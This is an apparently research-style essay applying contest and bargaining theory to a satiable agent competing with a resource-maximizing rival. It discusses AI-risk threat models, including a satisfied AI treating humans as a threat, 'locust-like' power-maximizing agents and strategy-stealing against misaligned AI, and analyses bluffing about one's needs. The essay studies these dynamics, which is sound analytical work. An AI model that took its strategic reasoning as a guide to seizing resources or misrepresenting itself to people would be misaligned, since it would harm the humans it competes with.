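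A short horizon also limits the value of protection. Suppose the power station faces a one-in-10,000 chance of destruction each year, and a wall would reduce this to one in 100,000. The wall would raise the station's chance of surviving a century from 99.0% to 99.9%, and its chance of surviving 10,000 years from 37% to 90%, a gain sixty times as large. An agent whose goal ends after a century has little reason to build the wall, and none to prepare for aliens who would arrive later.

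Against a known maximizer, certainty also takes a definite amount of resources. If the maximizer spent 8.26 units regardless, the bounded agent would need 818 units to win a lottery contest 99% of the time. But an idle stock of 100 makes the maximizer stay out, and anything beyond that adds nothing. Unknown rivals are harder to guard against, because no one knows how much they would value the prize. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that a satisfied AI might see humans as a threat because humans could build a rival superintelligence. Their claim is strongest for an agent with a very long horizon, rivals it can't foresee and resources it can't use for anything else.

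### What the maximizer can afford

A maximizer may want to spend more than it has. Against a bounded agent with no idle resources, it would choose to spend 8.26 units. If it had only 5 units and could not borrow, the bounded agent would respond by spending 2.07 units and would win 29% of the time instead of 9%. If the bounded agent had 50 idle units, it would win 91% of the time.

Above a certain level, the maximizer's wealth doesn't affect how much it spends. Against 50 idle units, it spends 20.7 whether it owns 30 units or a million, because each unit is worth the same to it however many it has. The deterrence condition therefore depends on how much the maximizer values the prize, but not on its wealth. A bounded agent can protect a small prize without matching its rival's total resources, as long as the rival counts what it would lose by attacking.

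Wealth can even reduce the share of its resources that a side puts into fighting. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) argued that smaller or poorer combatants often improve their position against richer ones because they have reason to invest relatively more in conflict. The richer side pulls further ahead only when the conflict is decisive enough.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas present a simple version of the model. Each side divides its resources between producing goods and producing weapons, and the two then fight over everything that both have produced. If the sides are equally productive, they spend the same amount on weapons in equilibrium:

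$$G = \frac{m}{m+1}\,\bar{R},$$

where $m$ is the decisiveness exponent and $\bar{R}$ is the average of their resources. Suppose the exponent is 1 and the sides start with 120 and 80 units. Each spends 50 on weapons, which is 42% of the richer side's resources and 62.5% of the poorer side's. Together they produce goods worth 100, and each expects to get half. The initial inequality has disappeared.

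The reason is that both sides can gain from what either produces, while weapons help only their owner. A poor side that stops producing reduces the total only slightly and improves its chance of taking what its rival has made. If the richer side has more than three times the resources, the poorer side spends everything it has on weapons and still expects less than its rival. With 160 and 40 units, the richer side spends 49 on weapons and expects 61 units of goods, while the poorer side expects 49. Hirshleifer called full equality the strong form of the paradox, and a narrower gap the weak form.

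The same model allows the two sides to differ in productivity, which brings it close to the case of an agent with idle resources. Suppose each side has 100 units, but one side's units produce only a quarter as much as the other's. With an exponent of 1, the less productive side puts 83 units into weapons, its rival puts in 42, and the less productive side wins two times in three. It arms more heavily because it gives up less production for each unit it puts into weapons. A satiated agent is an extreme example, since it has no use for anything more it could produce.

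Hirshleifer's result, the paradox of power, does not cover every conflict between rich and poor. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that it may fail when each side's production has diminishing returns. In *The paradox of power revisited*, Cruz and Torrens (2019) studied groups whose members fight one another over resources but cooperate against outsiders. They found that the paradox holds within the groups but not between them. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith studied the paradox experimentally in a handbook chapter, *The Paradox of Power*.

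The model also assumes that both sides want more goods. A poor agent that already has enough would not start a fight to get more, although it might fight hard to keep what it has. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi quotes Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, on two opposing effects of prosperity. A richer neighbor is a more tempting target, but richer people care less about each additional dollar. Garfinkel argues from data that people become satiated quickly enough for conflict to lose its appeal. This would not apply to a maximizer, and Assadi adds that it could change even for humans, since it is a fact about their present psychology.

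### What happens as the maximizer grows

A bounded agent may leave its surplus unused once it is satiated, while a maximizer reinvests whatever it does not spend. If both started with 50 spare units and the maximizer's grew by 5% a year, the maximizer would have 573 after fifty years and the bounded agent would still have 50.

This does not by itself defeat the bounded agent. The maximizer still would not spend more than 100 to win a prize worth 100. The opportunity to invest does not change that, because a unit taken from the rival would grow at the same rate as a unit saved by not fighting. But growth does allow a poor maximizer to launch attacks that it previously lacked the resources for. It may also bring better weapons. If each unit of attack became 5% more effective every year and defense did not improve, then about every fourteen years the defense advantage would halve and the idle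 stock needed for deterrence would double.

The bounded agent could avoid falling behind by copying its rival. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) considers whether people could do this against AI systems that do not share their values. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to gain long-run influence, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains about as much. A bounded agent could likewise accumulate resources and improve its weapons exactly as a maximizer does, but use them only for defense. An outside observer could not tell the two apart until late in the process.

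Christiano concedes in the essay that actors who care less than average about the long term will have a smaller share of influence over it, but argues that this may give AI systems only a one-time advantage and does not change the basic dynamics. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai objects that even a one-time advantage could deprive humanity of much of the universe's potential value, and that people may be unable to understand a complex strategy well enough to copy it. The first objection matters less to a bounded agent, which can manage with a small share if that is enough to defend what it needs, but the second applies in full.

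Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, gave a talk in July 2025 about a kind of rival that makes copying fail. An agent that wants to make paperclips acquires resources in order to use them, so it loses something when it wastes them. An agent with "locust-like" values wants only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Its rivals cannot match this without destroying what they were competing for. Nor can they agree with it to stop, because it does not regard the waste as a loss. (Carlsmith said later in the talk that the word "locust" was unfair, and suggested "power maximizer" instead.)

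Such an agent differs from an ordinary maximizer in its cost of effort. If it counts half of what it spends on fighting as consumption it wanted anyway, each unit of effort costs it 0.5, so it fights as if the prize were worth 200 instead of 100. It would spend 50 units against an idle stock of 50, and the bounded agent would keep the prize only half the time. Deterring it would require a stock of 200. If it values fighting as highly as anything else it could do with its resources, no stock deters it.

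Carlsmith lists other reasons copying might fail. Some agents refuse to lie or steal, some have something fragile to protect, and some spend resources on keeping their values from drifting. The power station belongs in the second group, since it has to keep working in one place while its rival can move and hide.

No locust-like agents exist yet, and Carlsmith presents them as a possibility to examine. Assadi describes how competition might produce them. As a civilization spreads through space without coordination, agents that use some of their resources for other purposes might gradually lose out to agents that only copy themselves and claim more space.

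### Whether defense is cheap

If defense takes far fewer resources than attack, a bounded agent can ignore its rivals' growth. Assadi gives the example of hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands. Farming societies displaced hunter-gatherers from good land on the major continents, but for thousands of years farmers could not cross the ocean in large numbers, so remote islanders kept their way of life without outcompeting anyone. This protection lasted only until ships improved, which suggests that a bounded agent should not assume its defensive advantage is permanent.

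Some writers expect outer space to favor defenders. Assadi mentions arguments from its geometry and physics, including that the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another in tens of billions of years. But Assadi considers it unclear which side technology will ultimately favor, and notes that reaching a secure position might require people to give up consumption now for benefits in the distant future. Carlsmith reports often meeting people who are confident that defense wins in space, but does not share their confidence. If defense does not win, a small reserve will not be enough, and agents with modest goals will have to match the arsenals of locust-like rivals that enjoy building weapons.

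Garfinkel and Skaperdas say that a defender typically, but not always, has an advantage, and that they knew of no empirical estimates of any contest success function for armed conflict. A modeller therefore has to assume a defense advantage and try several values. With an idle stock of 50, an advantage of 1 gives the bounded agent a 71% chance, 1.5 gives it 87%, and 2 keeps the maximizer out.

A strong defense advantage can also make the prize more attractive. *Fighting against the odds* (Mehlum and Moene, 2005) studies struggles for power in which the winner gains an edge in later fights, for instance by controlling the army and the police. A larger edge makes winning more valuable, so fighting may intensify as the two sides become less equal. The same could happen if capturing the stock also brings a position that is easy to defend. Suppose the bounded agent has 100 idle units and a defense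 advantage of 1.5, which gives it an effective defense of 150. That would deter a maximizer that values the prize at 100. But if holding the position is worth another 60, the maximizer values the prize at 160 and attacks.

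## Checking who moves first and what each side knows

In the contests solved so far, except the war of attrition, both sides choose their effort at the same time and know each other's valuations. Choices count as simultaneous if the second side to act cannot see what the first did. Changing either condition can change who concedes, even if the valuations stay at 100 and 10.

### A leader and a follower in the lottery contest

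Suppose the bounded agent spends $y$ first, and the maximizer sees this before choosing its own effort $x$. The maximizer's best reply follows from the same condition as before, $Vy/(x+y)^2 = 1$, which gives

$$x = \sqrt{Vy} - y.$$

The bounded agent can work this out in advance. Total effort will be $\sqrt{Vy}$, so its own payoff will be

$$v\,\frac{y}{\sqrt{Vy}} - y = v\sqrt{\frac{y}{V}} - y,$$

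which is highest at $y = v^2/(4V)$. With valuations of 100 and 10, the bounded agent spends 0.25 and the maximizer replies with 4.75.

If the maximizer leads instead, its payoff is $V\sqrt{x/v} - x$ as long as $x$ is below 10. The payoff rises until $x$ reaches 10, where the bounded agent gives up and further effort can't improve the maximizer's chance of winning. So the maximizer spends 10 and wins for certain.

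| Who moves first | Bounded agent's effort | Maximizer's effort | Bounded agent's chance | Bounded agent's payoff | Maximizer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded agent | 0.25 | 4.75 | 5% | 0.25 | 90.25 |
| Neither | 0.83 | 8.26 | 9.1% | 0.08 | 82.6 |
| Maximizer | 0 | 10 | 0% | 0 | 90 |

Both sides do best when the bounded agent moves first. It wins less often than in the simultaneous contest, which lowers its expected winnings by 0.41, but it saves 0.58 in effort. The maximizer gains more, because it wins more often with little more than half the effort.

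Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, found that a favorite that commits first generally spends more than it would in simultaneous play, while an underdog that commits first spends less. This follows from the responses already seen in simultaneous play, where the favorite spends less if the underdog holds back, and the underdog spends less if the favorite spends heavily. Morgan and Várdy (2005) also describe these responses in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*. In the running example, the maximizer can drive its rival out by committing first because it values the prize at least twice as much.

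### Who would choose to lead

Baik and Shogren (1992) and Leininger (1993) let the players choose the order. Each player first announces whether it will spend early or late, and if both name the same time, they play the simultaneous contest. In the running example, the bounded agent does better by choosing early, whatever the maximizer does. The bounded agent gets 0.25 instead of 0.08 if the maximizer goes late, and 0.08 instead of 0 if the maximizer goes early. The maximizer can foresee this, and its best response is to wait. According to *More on more efficient rent seeking and strategic behavior in contests* (1994), Leininger proved that the weaker player always leads in the only equilibrium and that total spending is lower than in the simultaneous contest. In the running example, total spending falls from 9.1 units to 5.

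The roles depend on the valuations, so they can change with what the two sides are fighting over. If the power station and the maximizer both value the ten needed units at 10, each spends 2.5 no matter who moves first. If the station cannot run without those units, it is the favorite and should wait while the maximizer makes a token attack of 0.25.

Idle resources also make the bounded agent the favorite. When a spare unit is worth only 0.01 elsewhere, the agent values the prize at 1,000 units. If it commits 100 spare units to defense before the maximizer moves, it is certain to keep the prize and gives up only 1 in value. Its payoff is then 9, compared with 8.26 in the simultaneous contest. Waiting for the maximizer to attack with 2.5 units and replying with 47.5 would give it slightly more, 9.03. An agent that is unsure whether the maximizer will move first therefore has little to lose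 by building its defenses early.

The pattern can fail if fighting damages the prize. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi (2010), in *Endogenous Timing in General Rent-Seeking and Conflict Models*, studied contests in which each side's effort makes the prize smaller, as in a war over territory. The players may then prefer to move at the same time, there may be more than one equilibrium, and the favorite may move first. If effort hurts the players only by shrinking the prize, a sequential order is never the only equilibrium. When a sequential order is the only equilibrium, the leader still spends less than it would if both moved at the same time.

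### What leading requires

A leader influences its rival only through effort that the rival sees and believes to be final. A bounded agent that leads with 0.25 units must therefore show that it will not add more. Once the maximizer has replied with 4.75, the bounded agent would like to raise its total to 2.14, which would increase its payoff from 0.25 to 0.97. A maximizer that expects this will not limit its effort to 4.75. A maximizer that leads with 10 units must make that effort impossible to withdraw, because it would like to take most of it back after its rival has given up.

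Many contests let participants add to their earlier spending. Romano and Yildirim (2003) give the example of American interest groups, which can contribute repeatedly to the same politicians' campaigns. A bounded agent can move first with modest spending only if something prevents a second round, such as a deadline, a sealed budget or a defense that takes too long to extend.

Moving first also helps only if the rival observes the leader's effort. Morgan and Várdy showed that if observing it costs the follower anything, leading has no value in a contest of this kind. A follower that can predict the leader's effort has no reason to pay to see it. But if the maximizer assumed an effort of 0.25 without looking, the bounded agent would secretly spend 2.14. The only efforts consistent with this reasoning are those of the simultaneous contest, 0.83 and 8.26.

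The result depends on what the follower can observe. In a contest such as a long jump, the second athlete sees how far the first one jumped, and luck makes that distance unpredictable. Looking is therefore worth a little trouble, and Morgan and Várdy found that the leader keeps its full advantage in this case. Pelosse (2024) found another exception in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, where the follower can buy a more or less precise signal of the leader's effort and the leader randomizes. But that proof covers a favorite that leads, so it doesn't help a weak agent trying to lead with modest effort. The weak agent would do better to make its effort visible without the rival having to decide to look, for example through a monitor that reports continuously.

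Experiments only partly support the theory. *Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) found that favorites who moved first spent more than they did in simultaneous play, and that underdogs often chose the best reply. *An experiment on sequential rent-seeking* (Weimann, Yang and Vogt, 2000) found that second movers did better than first movers, and that their opportunity to exploit first movers kept the pairs from reaching a fair and efficient outcome. A bounded agent that moves first with a small effort risks being exploited in this way.

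### Timing when the bigger spender wins

In an all-pay auction, the bounded agent gains nothing by going first. The maximizer would outspend any bid below 100, and the prize is worth only 10 to the bounded agent. The bounded agent therefore spends nothing, and the maximizer takes the prize for almost nothing. If the maximizer goes first, it must spend 10 to keep the bounded agent out. *The Generalized Stackelberg Equilibrium of the All-Pay Auction with Complete Information* (Konrad and Leininger, 2005) extended this result to any number of players with different costs. The strongest player prefers to move late, and the others have an expected payoff of zero regardless of when they move.

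The maximizer's payoff is thus 100 if the bounded agent moves first, and 90 if the maximizer moves first or both move at the same time. Unlike in the lottery contest, the bounded agent has no reason to move first.

In *A model of two-stage all-pay auction and the role of commitment*, Hirata (2011) models a contest in which both sides spend in a first period, see the result, and can then spend more in a second. The weaker side always spends nothing in the first period, but the stronger side can commit any amount up to the weaker side's valuation. In the running example, the payoffs remain 90 and 0 in every case, but behavior changes considerably.

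| Maximizer's early commitment | Bounded agent concedes | Bounded agent wins | Average total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5% | 5.5 |
| 5 | 95% | 3.75% | 6.6 |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 10 |

The maximizer's early effort gives the bounded agent less reason to fight, but the maximizer cannot recover that effort when the bounded agent concedes. These two effects on the maximizer's payoff cancel exactly, so the model does not determine how much the maximizer commits early. If early effort has even a slight advantage, the maximizer commits the full 10 at once and the bounded agent always concedes. Hirata's example is a politician who gives a little more weight to early contributions than to late ones. A modeller who finds such an advantage, perhaps because weapons cost less to build before a crisis, can therefore predict that the bounded agent will always concede, rather than usually.

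### When valuations are private

A follower in the lottery contest needs to know only how much the leader has spent. The maximizer's best reply to 0.25 units is 4.75 whether the leader values the prize at 10 or at 1,000, as long as the leader cannot add more. When both sides move at once, each has to guess the other's effort, and so its valuation. (Linster (1993), in *Stackelberg Rent-Seeking*, treats leaders and followers with incomplete information about valuations.)

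Malueg and Yates (2004), in *Rent Seeking With Private Values*, compared a contest in which each player's valuation is private with one in which both valuations are public. They found that players are indifferent between the two before they know whom they will face, and that players compete less hard when their valuations are more likely to be far apart.

A small example shows how the indifference arises. Suppose each of two players independently values the prize at 10 or 100 with equal probability and knows only its own valuation. In equilibrium, a player who values the prize at 10 spends 1.66, and one who values it at 100 spends 16.6. These are exactly the averages of what each would spend if it could see its rival's valuation. Average payoffs are also the same in both cases, but payoffs for particular pairs of valuations differ.

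| Pair | Payoffs with private valuations | Payoffs with public valuations |
|---|---|---|
| Two bounded agents | 3.34 each | 2.50 each |
| Bounded agent and maximizer | −0.75 and 74.3 | 0.08 and 82.6 |
| Two maximizers | 33.4 each | 25 each |

When the two sides are unequal, both would be better off knowing it, because without that knowledge each spends too much. Equal rivals do better not knowing, because each holds back in case the other is a different kind of agent. In this example, the bounded agent takes part whether or not it knows what kind of rival it faces, but against a maximizer it spends twice as much as it would with full knowledge.

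The bounded agent may also stay out. Suppose it values the prize at 10 and the maximizer values it at 100. Both sides know the maximizer's valuation, but the maximizer thinks its rival's is equally likely to be 10 or 100. The maximizer therefore spends 11.1 units in case the rival is strong. That is more than the prize is worth to the bounded agent, so the bounded agent concedes. It would do so whenever the maximizer put the chance of a strong rival at about 46% or more. If the maximizer had known its rival's valuation, the bounded agent would have competed.

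*Rent-seeking contests with private valuations* (Gallice, 2014) gives the players even less information. Each knows its own valuation and the average valuation, and assumes that every rival's valuation equals the average and that every rival reasons the same way. With two players, each expects the other to spend a quarter of the average, so it enters only if its own valuation is above that amount. The bounded agent stays out if the average is 40 or more.

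| Average valuation | Bounded agent's effort | Maximizer's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.50 | 13.3 |
| 20 | 2.07 | 17.4 |
| 40 | 0 | 21.6 |
| 55 | 0 | 23.3 |

Equal chances of 10 and 100 also average 55, yet the bounded agent stays out here and spends 1.66 in the earlier example. Gallice's player expects a typical rival to spend 13.75 for certain. The player in the earlier example knows that half of its possible rivals will spend only 1.66, and a small effort against them is well worth making. A modeller therefore needs to know the range of rivals an agent has in mind, because the average can mislead.

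With more players, misjudging rivals can make a player either too willing or too reluctant to join. In one of Gallice's examples, three players value the prize at 36, 25 and 16. A fourth player that knew these valuations would join only if its own were above about 15.4. If it knew only that the average valuation was 16, it would join with any valuation above 9, because it would underestimate its rivals' valuations. If it thought the average were 30, it would join only with a valuation above 16.9.

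### Private valuations when the bigger spender wins

In an all-pay auction with known valuations, total spending falls when one of two equal rivals becomes stronger. Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, showed that this effect reverses when valuations are private. In the model, both sides draw their valuations from distributions of the same shape, but one side's range may reach higher. If the ranges start out equal, slightly raising the top of one side's range makes both sides spend more on average.

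Suppose the bounded agent's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and the maximizer's anything from 0 to 100. Kirkegaard's formulas give the following averages, compared with a contest in which the valuations are known to be 10 and 100.

| Top of the maximizer's range | Total spending, private valuations | Total spending, known valuations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 5.5 |

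When valuations are private, total spending peaks when the stronger side's range of valuations is about 12.3 times as wide as the weaker side's. At the running example's ratio of ten, total spending still rises as the ratio increases.

The average combines two opposite reactions. Facing an equal rival, a bounded agent with a valuation of 10 spends 5 units, and one with a valuation of 5 spends 1.25. When the rival's range widens to 100, the first raises its spending to 9.1 and the second cuts its spending to 0.004. Kirkegaard explains that an agent with a lot to gain can still win by spending more, while one with little to gain does better to save its effort. No bounded agent with a positive valuation concedes outright in this example, but about two-thirds of them spend less than 0.1 units, which is close to conceding.

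The shape of the valuation distributions determines whether anyone concedes outright. In an example from Amann and Leininger, both sides' valuations lie between 0 and 1, with averages of 5/6 for the stronger side and 2/3 for the weaker. The weaker side spends nothing when its valuation is below 3/8, which happens 14% of the time. If both valuations were known to equal their averages, it would concede 20% of the time. The weaker side takes part more often under private information here because its rival might have a low valuation.

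How much this matters depends on the amount of uncertainty. Amann and Leininger proved that, for equal valuations, the distribution of efforts approaches the full-knowledge result as uncertainty disappears. Kirkegaard found that a slight advantage for one of two equal sides raises total spending however small the uncertainty is, unlike in the full-knowledge model. This result assumes that valuations close to zero are always possible, if perhaps very unlikely. The full-knowledge model is therefore a reasonable guide to how much unequal agents spend, but a poor guide to how spending changes when one of two equal agents becomes slightly stronger.

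### Whether to look strong or admit to a small need

If the maximizer has to guess, the bounded agent may want to influence the guess. In the lottery contest, the worst way to do this is to pose as a maximizer, even though a rival that will fight hard might seem less likely to be attacked.

Suppose the maximizer believes the bounded agent has a particular valuation and spends what it would against a rival with that valuation. The bounded agent, whose true valuation is still 10, knows this and chooses the effort that serves it best.

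| Valuation the maximizer believes | Maximizer's effort, lottery contest | Bounded agent's payoff, lottery contest | Bounded agent's payoff, all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 4.72 | 9 |
| 5 | 4.54 | 1.07 | 5 |
| 10 (the truth) | 8.26 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 100 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 8.26 | 0.08 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 4.72 | 9.9 |

The maximizer fights hardest against an equal, so the bounded agent gains by appearing weaker than it is, which makes its rival relax, or so much stronger that its rival is discouraged. In the lottery contest, exaggerating strength helps only if the maximizer comes to believe that the bounded agent's valuation is above 1,000. Exaggeration works more easily in the all-pay auction, where the maximizer sometimes concedes if it believes that valuation is anything above 100.

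These figures also show when the bounded agent gains by correcting the maximizer's belief about its valuation. In the lottery contest, the bounded agent does better to reveal the truth if that belief is between 10 and 1,000, and to keep quiet if it is above 1,000. In the all-pay auction, the bounded agent gets nothing by revealing the truth, and it does better to keep quiet whenever the belief is above 100.

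Talk alone may not change the maximizer's mind, because agents of every kind would like to seem hopelessly weak or overwhelmingly strong. A claim of strength is more convincing if the agent shows something a weaker agent could not build, such as defenses that have no other use and already contain a large stock of spare machinery. A leader needs to make the same kind of visible, irreversible effort.

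An agent can also show that its need is small by promising to give up part of the prize. *Signaling in a Rent-Seeking Contest with One-Sided Asymmetric Information* (2017) mentions a litigant who gives away part of the compensation if the lawsuit succeeds, perhaps to charity. The power station could similarly promise to destroy any fuel left after its century of operation. If it won the stock of 100 units, it would lose nothing by destroying the ninety it didn't need. A maximizer making the same promise would give up ninety units it wanted. The promise therefore distinguishes the two kinds of agent, provided someone can enforce it.

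Admitting to a small need has a further advantage if the stock can be divided, since a maximizer that would rather settle than fight can then do so by giving up only a small share. The admission is also easier to believe than a claim of strength, because a maximizer that pretended to need only ten units would get ten, whereas it could expect 25 from fighting an equal rival for the whole stock. It would have a reason to pretend only if it could accept the ten units and later come back for more.

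An agent can reveal that its need is small and still show that it would fight hard to meet it. Suppose the station can show from its fuel records that it needs ten units, and from its engineering plans that it cannot run without them. The maximizer then has two reasons to leave those units alone. They would add little to its stock, and the station would fight hard for them. If the station hid the size of its need, the maximizer would prepare to fight for the whole stock, and if it hid the urgency, the ten units would look like an easy target.

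## Checking whether both sides would rather divide the prize

In the contests so far, the winner takes the whole stock. But fuel can be shared, and in the running example the bounded agent can use only ten of the 100 units. Suppose the two sides can divide the stock before either spends anything, and fight over all of it only if they cannot agree. Each side will then reject any division that gives it less than it expects from the fight.

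In the lottery contest, fighting leaves the maximizer with an expected 82.6 units and the bounded agent with 0.08. If the maximizer instead cedes ten units, it keeps 90 and the bounded agent gets all it can use, so both do better. Together they gain 17.3 units. About 9.1 of these are effort they no longer spend. The other 8.2 come from avoiding the one-in-eleven chance that the bounded agent wins the whole prize and has no use for ninety units of it.

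In the all-pay auction, the maximizer's expected payoff from fighting is 90, the same amount it would keep after ceding the ten units the satiable agent needs. It is therefore indifferent between fighting and ceding all ten, but it would gain by ceding only nine.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) considers the central puzzle about war to be why rivals fight when fighting is costly and both would have done better to reach the same outcome without it. An explanation of a war therefore has to show what stopped them from agreeing. Fearon doubts that many disputes are indivisible by nature, because rivals can usually make side payments, take turns or choose among outcomes at random.

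The two sides can therefore make a deal even if the stock is indivisible. They could draw lots with the same odds as the lottery contest, ten to one in the maximizer's favor. Because neither would spend anything, the maximizer's payoff would rise from 82.6 to 90.9 and the bounded agent's from 0.08 to 0.91. The bounded agent would still do far better if they could divide the stock, because a tenth of it would meet its whole need.

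### The largest need the maximizer would meet in full

Let the need be a fraction $k$ of the prize, and let $V$ be what the prize is worth to the maximizer. The bounded agent's valuation is then $kV$, and the lottery formula gives the maximizer $V/(1+k)^2$ if it fights. If it cedes the whole need, it keeps $(1-k)V$. Ceding is better if

$$(1-k)(1+k)^2 > 1.$$

Multiplying out the left side and subtracting 1 gives $k - k^2 - k^3 > 0$. Dividing by $k$ leaves

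$$k + k^2 < 1, \qquad k < \frac{\sqrt{5}-1}{2} \approx 0.618.$$

The maximizer therefore does better by giving the satiable agent all it needs than by fighting, as long as that need is below about 62% of the prize.

| Units the bounded agent needs | Maximizer's payoff from fighting | Maximizer's payoff from ceding the whole need | Bounded agent's payoff from fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82.6 | 90 | 0.08 |
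| 30 | 59.2 | 70 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 44.4 | 50 | 5.6 |
| 61.8 | 38.2 | 38.2 | 9.0 |
| 80 | 30.9 | 20 | 15.8 |

A deal is still possible when the bounded agent needs more. If it needs 80 units, both sides would rather accept any division that gives it between 15.8 and 69.1 units than fight. This assumes that the agent benefits from getting only part of what it needs. If the station could not start up with fewer than 80 units, no fixed division would satisfy both sides, and they would have to draw lots for the 80 units.

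The 62% limit applies only to the lottery contest. In the all-pay auction, the maximizer's payoff from fighting is $V$ minus the bounded agent's valuation. It would keep the same amount by ceding the whole need, so it is indifferent between fighting and ceding, however large the need is. In a war of attrition where each side has a 1% chance of never quitting, the maximizer expects 98.4 from fighting and would cede at most 1.6 units. A modeller therefore has to know which contest would follow if talks fail before predicting a deal.

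### Where the two sides would settle

Many divisions are better for both sides than fighting, and choosing among them requires a theory of bargaining. The best-known is the Nash solution, which selects the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without a deal. Rausser and Simon explain in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (2016) that this solution follows from four axioms, including that the bargainers leave no joint gain unused and that the outcome does not depend on how anyone scales a utility function.

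If the bounded agent gets $s$ units, it gains $s - 0.08$ over its lottery fallback, and the maximizer gains $100 - s - 82.64$. The product

$$(s - 0.08)(17.36 - s)$$

is largest at $s = 8.7$. In the all-pay auction, the product is $s(10 - s)$, which is largest at $s = 5$. The table gives the Nash solution for other fallbacks from the contests already solved.

| If the talks fail | Maximizer's fallback | Bounded agent's fallback | Bounded agent's share |
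|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery contest, both move at once | 82.6 | 0.08 | 8.7 |
| Lottery contest, bounded agent leads | 90.25 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Lottery contest, maximizer leads | 90 | 0 | 5 |
| All-pay auction | 90 | 0 | 5 |
| Lottery contest, bounded agent has 1 idle unit | 81 | 1 | 10 |
| Lottery contest, bounded agent has 50 idle units | 8.6 | 7.1 | 10 |

A single idle unit is enough to raise the bounded agent's share to its full need of ten. The agent can spend that unit on the fight at no loss, which raises its own fallback to 1 and lowers its rival's to 81. With 50 idle units, it could demand far more, but it has no use for more than ten.

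Another well-known rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain from any acceptable deal. In the lottery case, the maximizer could gain at most 17.3, and the bounded agent could gain at most 9.9 because its goal stops at ten units. This rule gives the bounded agent 6.4 units. With the same fallback but no cap on its goal, it would have received 8.7. A cap on an agent's goal can therefore reduce its share even when the agent never reaches the cap.

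### Why a satiable agent tends to bargain weakly

The bounded agent's main weakness is that its fallback is close to zero in the basic example. Two maximizers would each expect 25 from fighting and split the stock equally.

Diminishing returns can weaken a bargainer even when the fallbacks are equal. Suppose an agent with the exponential utility function and $a = 0.01$ bargains with a maximizer, and neither gets anything if the talks fail. The Nash solution gives these results:

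| Stock to divide | Exponential agent's share | Percentage of the stock | Percentage of its maximum utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44 | 44% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 218 | 22% | 89% |
| 1,000,000 | 921 | 0.09% | 99.99% |

The exponential agent has little to gain by holding out for more and a lot to lose if the talks fail. The economist Rasmusen's bargaining model uses the same intuition. Each player chooses how tough to be, and toughness makes the talks more likely to fail, so a player with more to lose has less reason to be tough. The more risk-averse player gets a smaller share in that model too.

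Rausser and Simon trace the general result to work by Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler in 1981. It holds if one bargainer is more averse than another to every risk. But Rausser and Simon show that a bargainer can be more averse to almost every risk and still be tougher against any opponent, if the exceptions are risks that involve a breakdown or something nearly as bad. Under the Nash solution, how tough a bargainer is depends on the percentage by which a slightly larger share would raise their utility.

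This matters for an agent that urgently needs a fixed amount. Suppose it needs ten units and its utility rises with the square of its share up to that amount, so half the need is worth only a quarter as much as the whole. In the all-pay case, it gets 6.7 units instead of 5, unless the two sides settle by drawing lots. It is tough until it has met its need and indifferent to any further gain. Osborne found another exception in a model of bargaining as a war of attrition, where a player's opponent may be worse off when the player becomes more risk-averse.

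A satiable agent may want only a small share of the prize, which makes a deal easier to reach. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the hypothetical example of one group that could build nearly the best future it can conceive of within the Milky Way, and another that values every galaxy equally. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes everything else, both get almost all they want.

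Two groups with linear goals have less to trade. If one wants galaxies full of people worshipping one god and the other wants the same for a different god, neither can give up a galaxy without losing as much as the other gains. They can still gain by not fighting. Two maximizers that split the running example's stock equally save 50 units of effort, more than the maximizer and the bounded agent save. Forethought's argument is about exchanging resources that each side already holds securely, but here the sides are deciding whether to fight over a stock that neither holds.

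The timing of a deal also matters if only part of an agent's goal is satiable. Forethought notes that people might get most of what they want from a deal made now, while their most urgent wants are unmet, but that a small share might no longer satisfy them once they are rich.

### When the size of the need is uncertain

Fearon's first explanation for failed bargains is that each side has private information about its strength and determination, and a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose the maximizer can make one offer to a rival that either needs ten units or is another maximizer. Another maximizer would expect 25 from fighting, so it would refuse any smaller offer.

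An offer of 25 units avoids a fight whichever rival the first maximizer faces, and leaves it with 75. An offer of 10 leaves it with 90 if the rival has a small need, but leads to a fight worth 25 to the first maximizer if the rival is a second maximizer. The smaller offer has the higher expected payoff if the chance of meeting a second maximizer is below 23%. At 20%, for example, it is worth 77 on average, so the first maximizer offers 10 and risks a fight that both sides would prefer to avoid.

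The satiable agent could try to prevent the fight by explaining what it wants, but the maximizer has reason to doubt the explanation, because even a satiable agent gains by exaggerating its need. If the two sides apply the Nash solution to the need it reports, it can get its full ten units by claiming to need about 11.7 in the lottery case, or 20 in the all-pay case. It has no reason to claim more, so its satiable goal limits how much it will exaggerate.

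AI systems may have better ways to share private information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, studies computer agents that can inspect one another and make commitments that depend on what they find. It also lets the agents set conditions for disclosing private information. A bounded agent could then reveal its true need only to a rival that has committed not to exploit the knowledge. Each agent would still need evidence that the program it inspected is the one its rival runs.

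### Whether the maximizer would come back for more

Fearon's second explanation is that one side may be unable to commit to the terms. Suppose the maximizer takes ninety units and leaves ten to the power station. If the maximizer later attacks for those ten, the two sides are evenly matched. In the lottery contest, each spends 2.5 and expects a payoff of 2.5. The maximizer therefore expects to gain by attacking, and the station's ten units are worth only 2.5 to the station.

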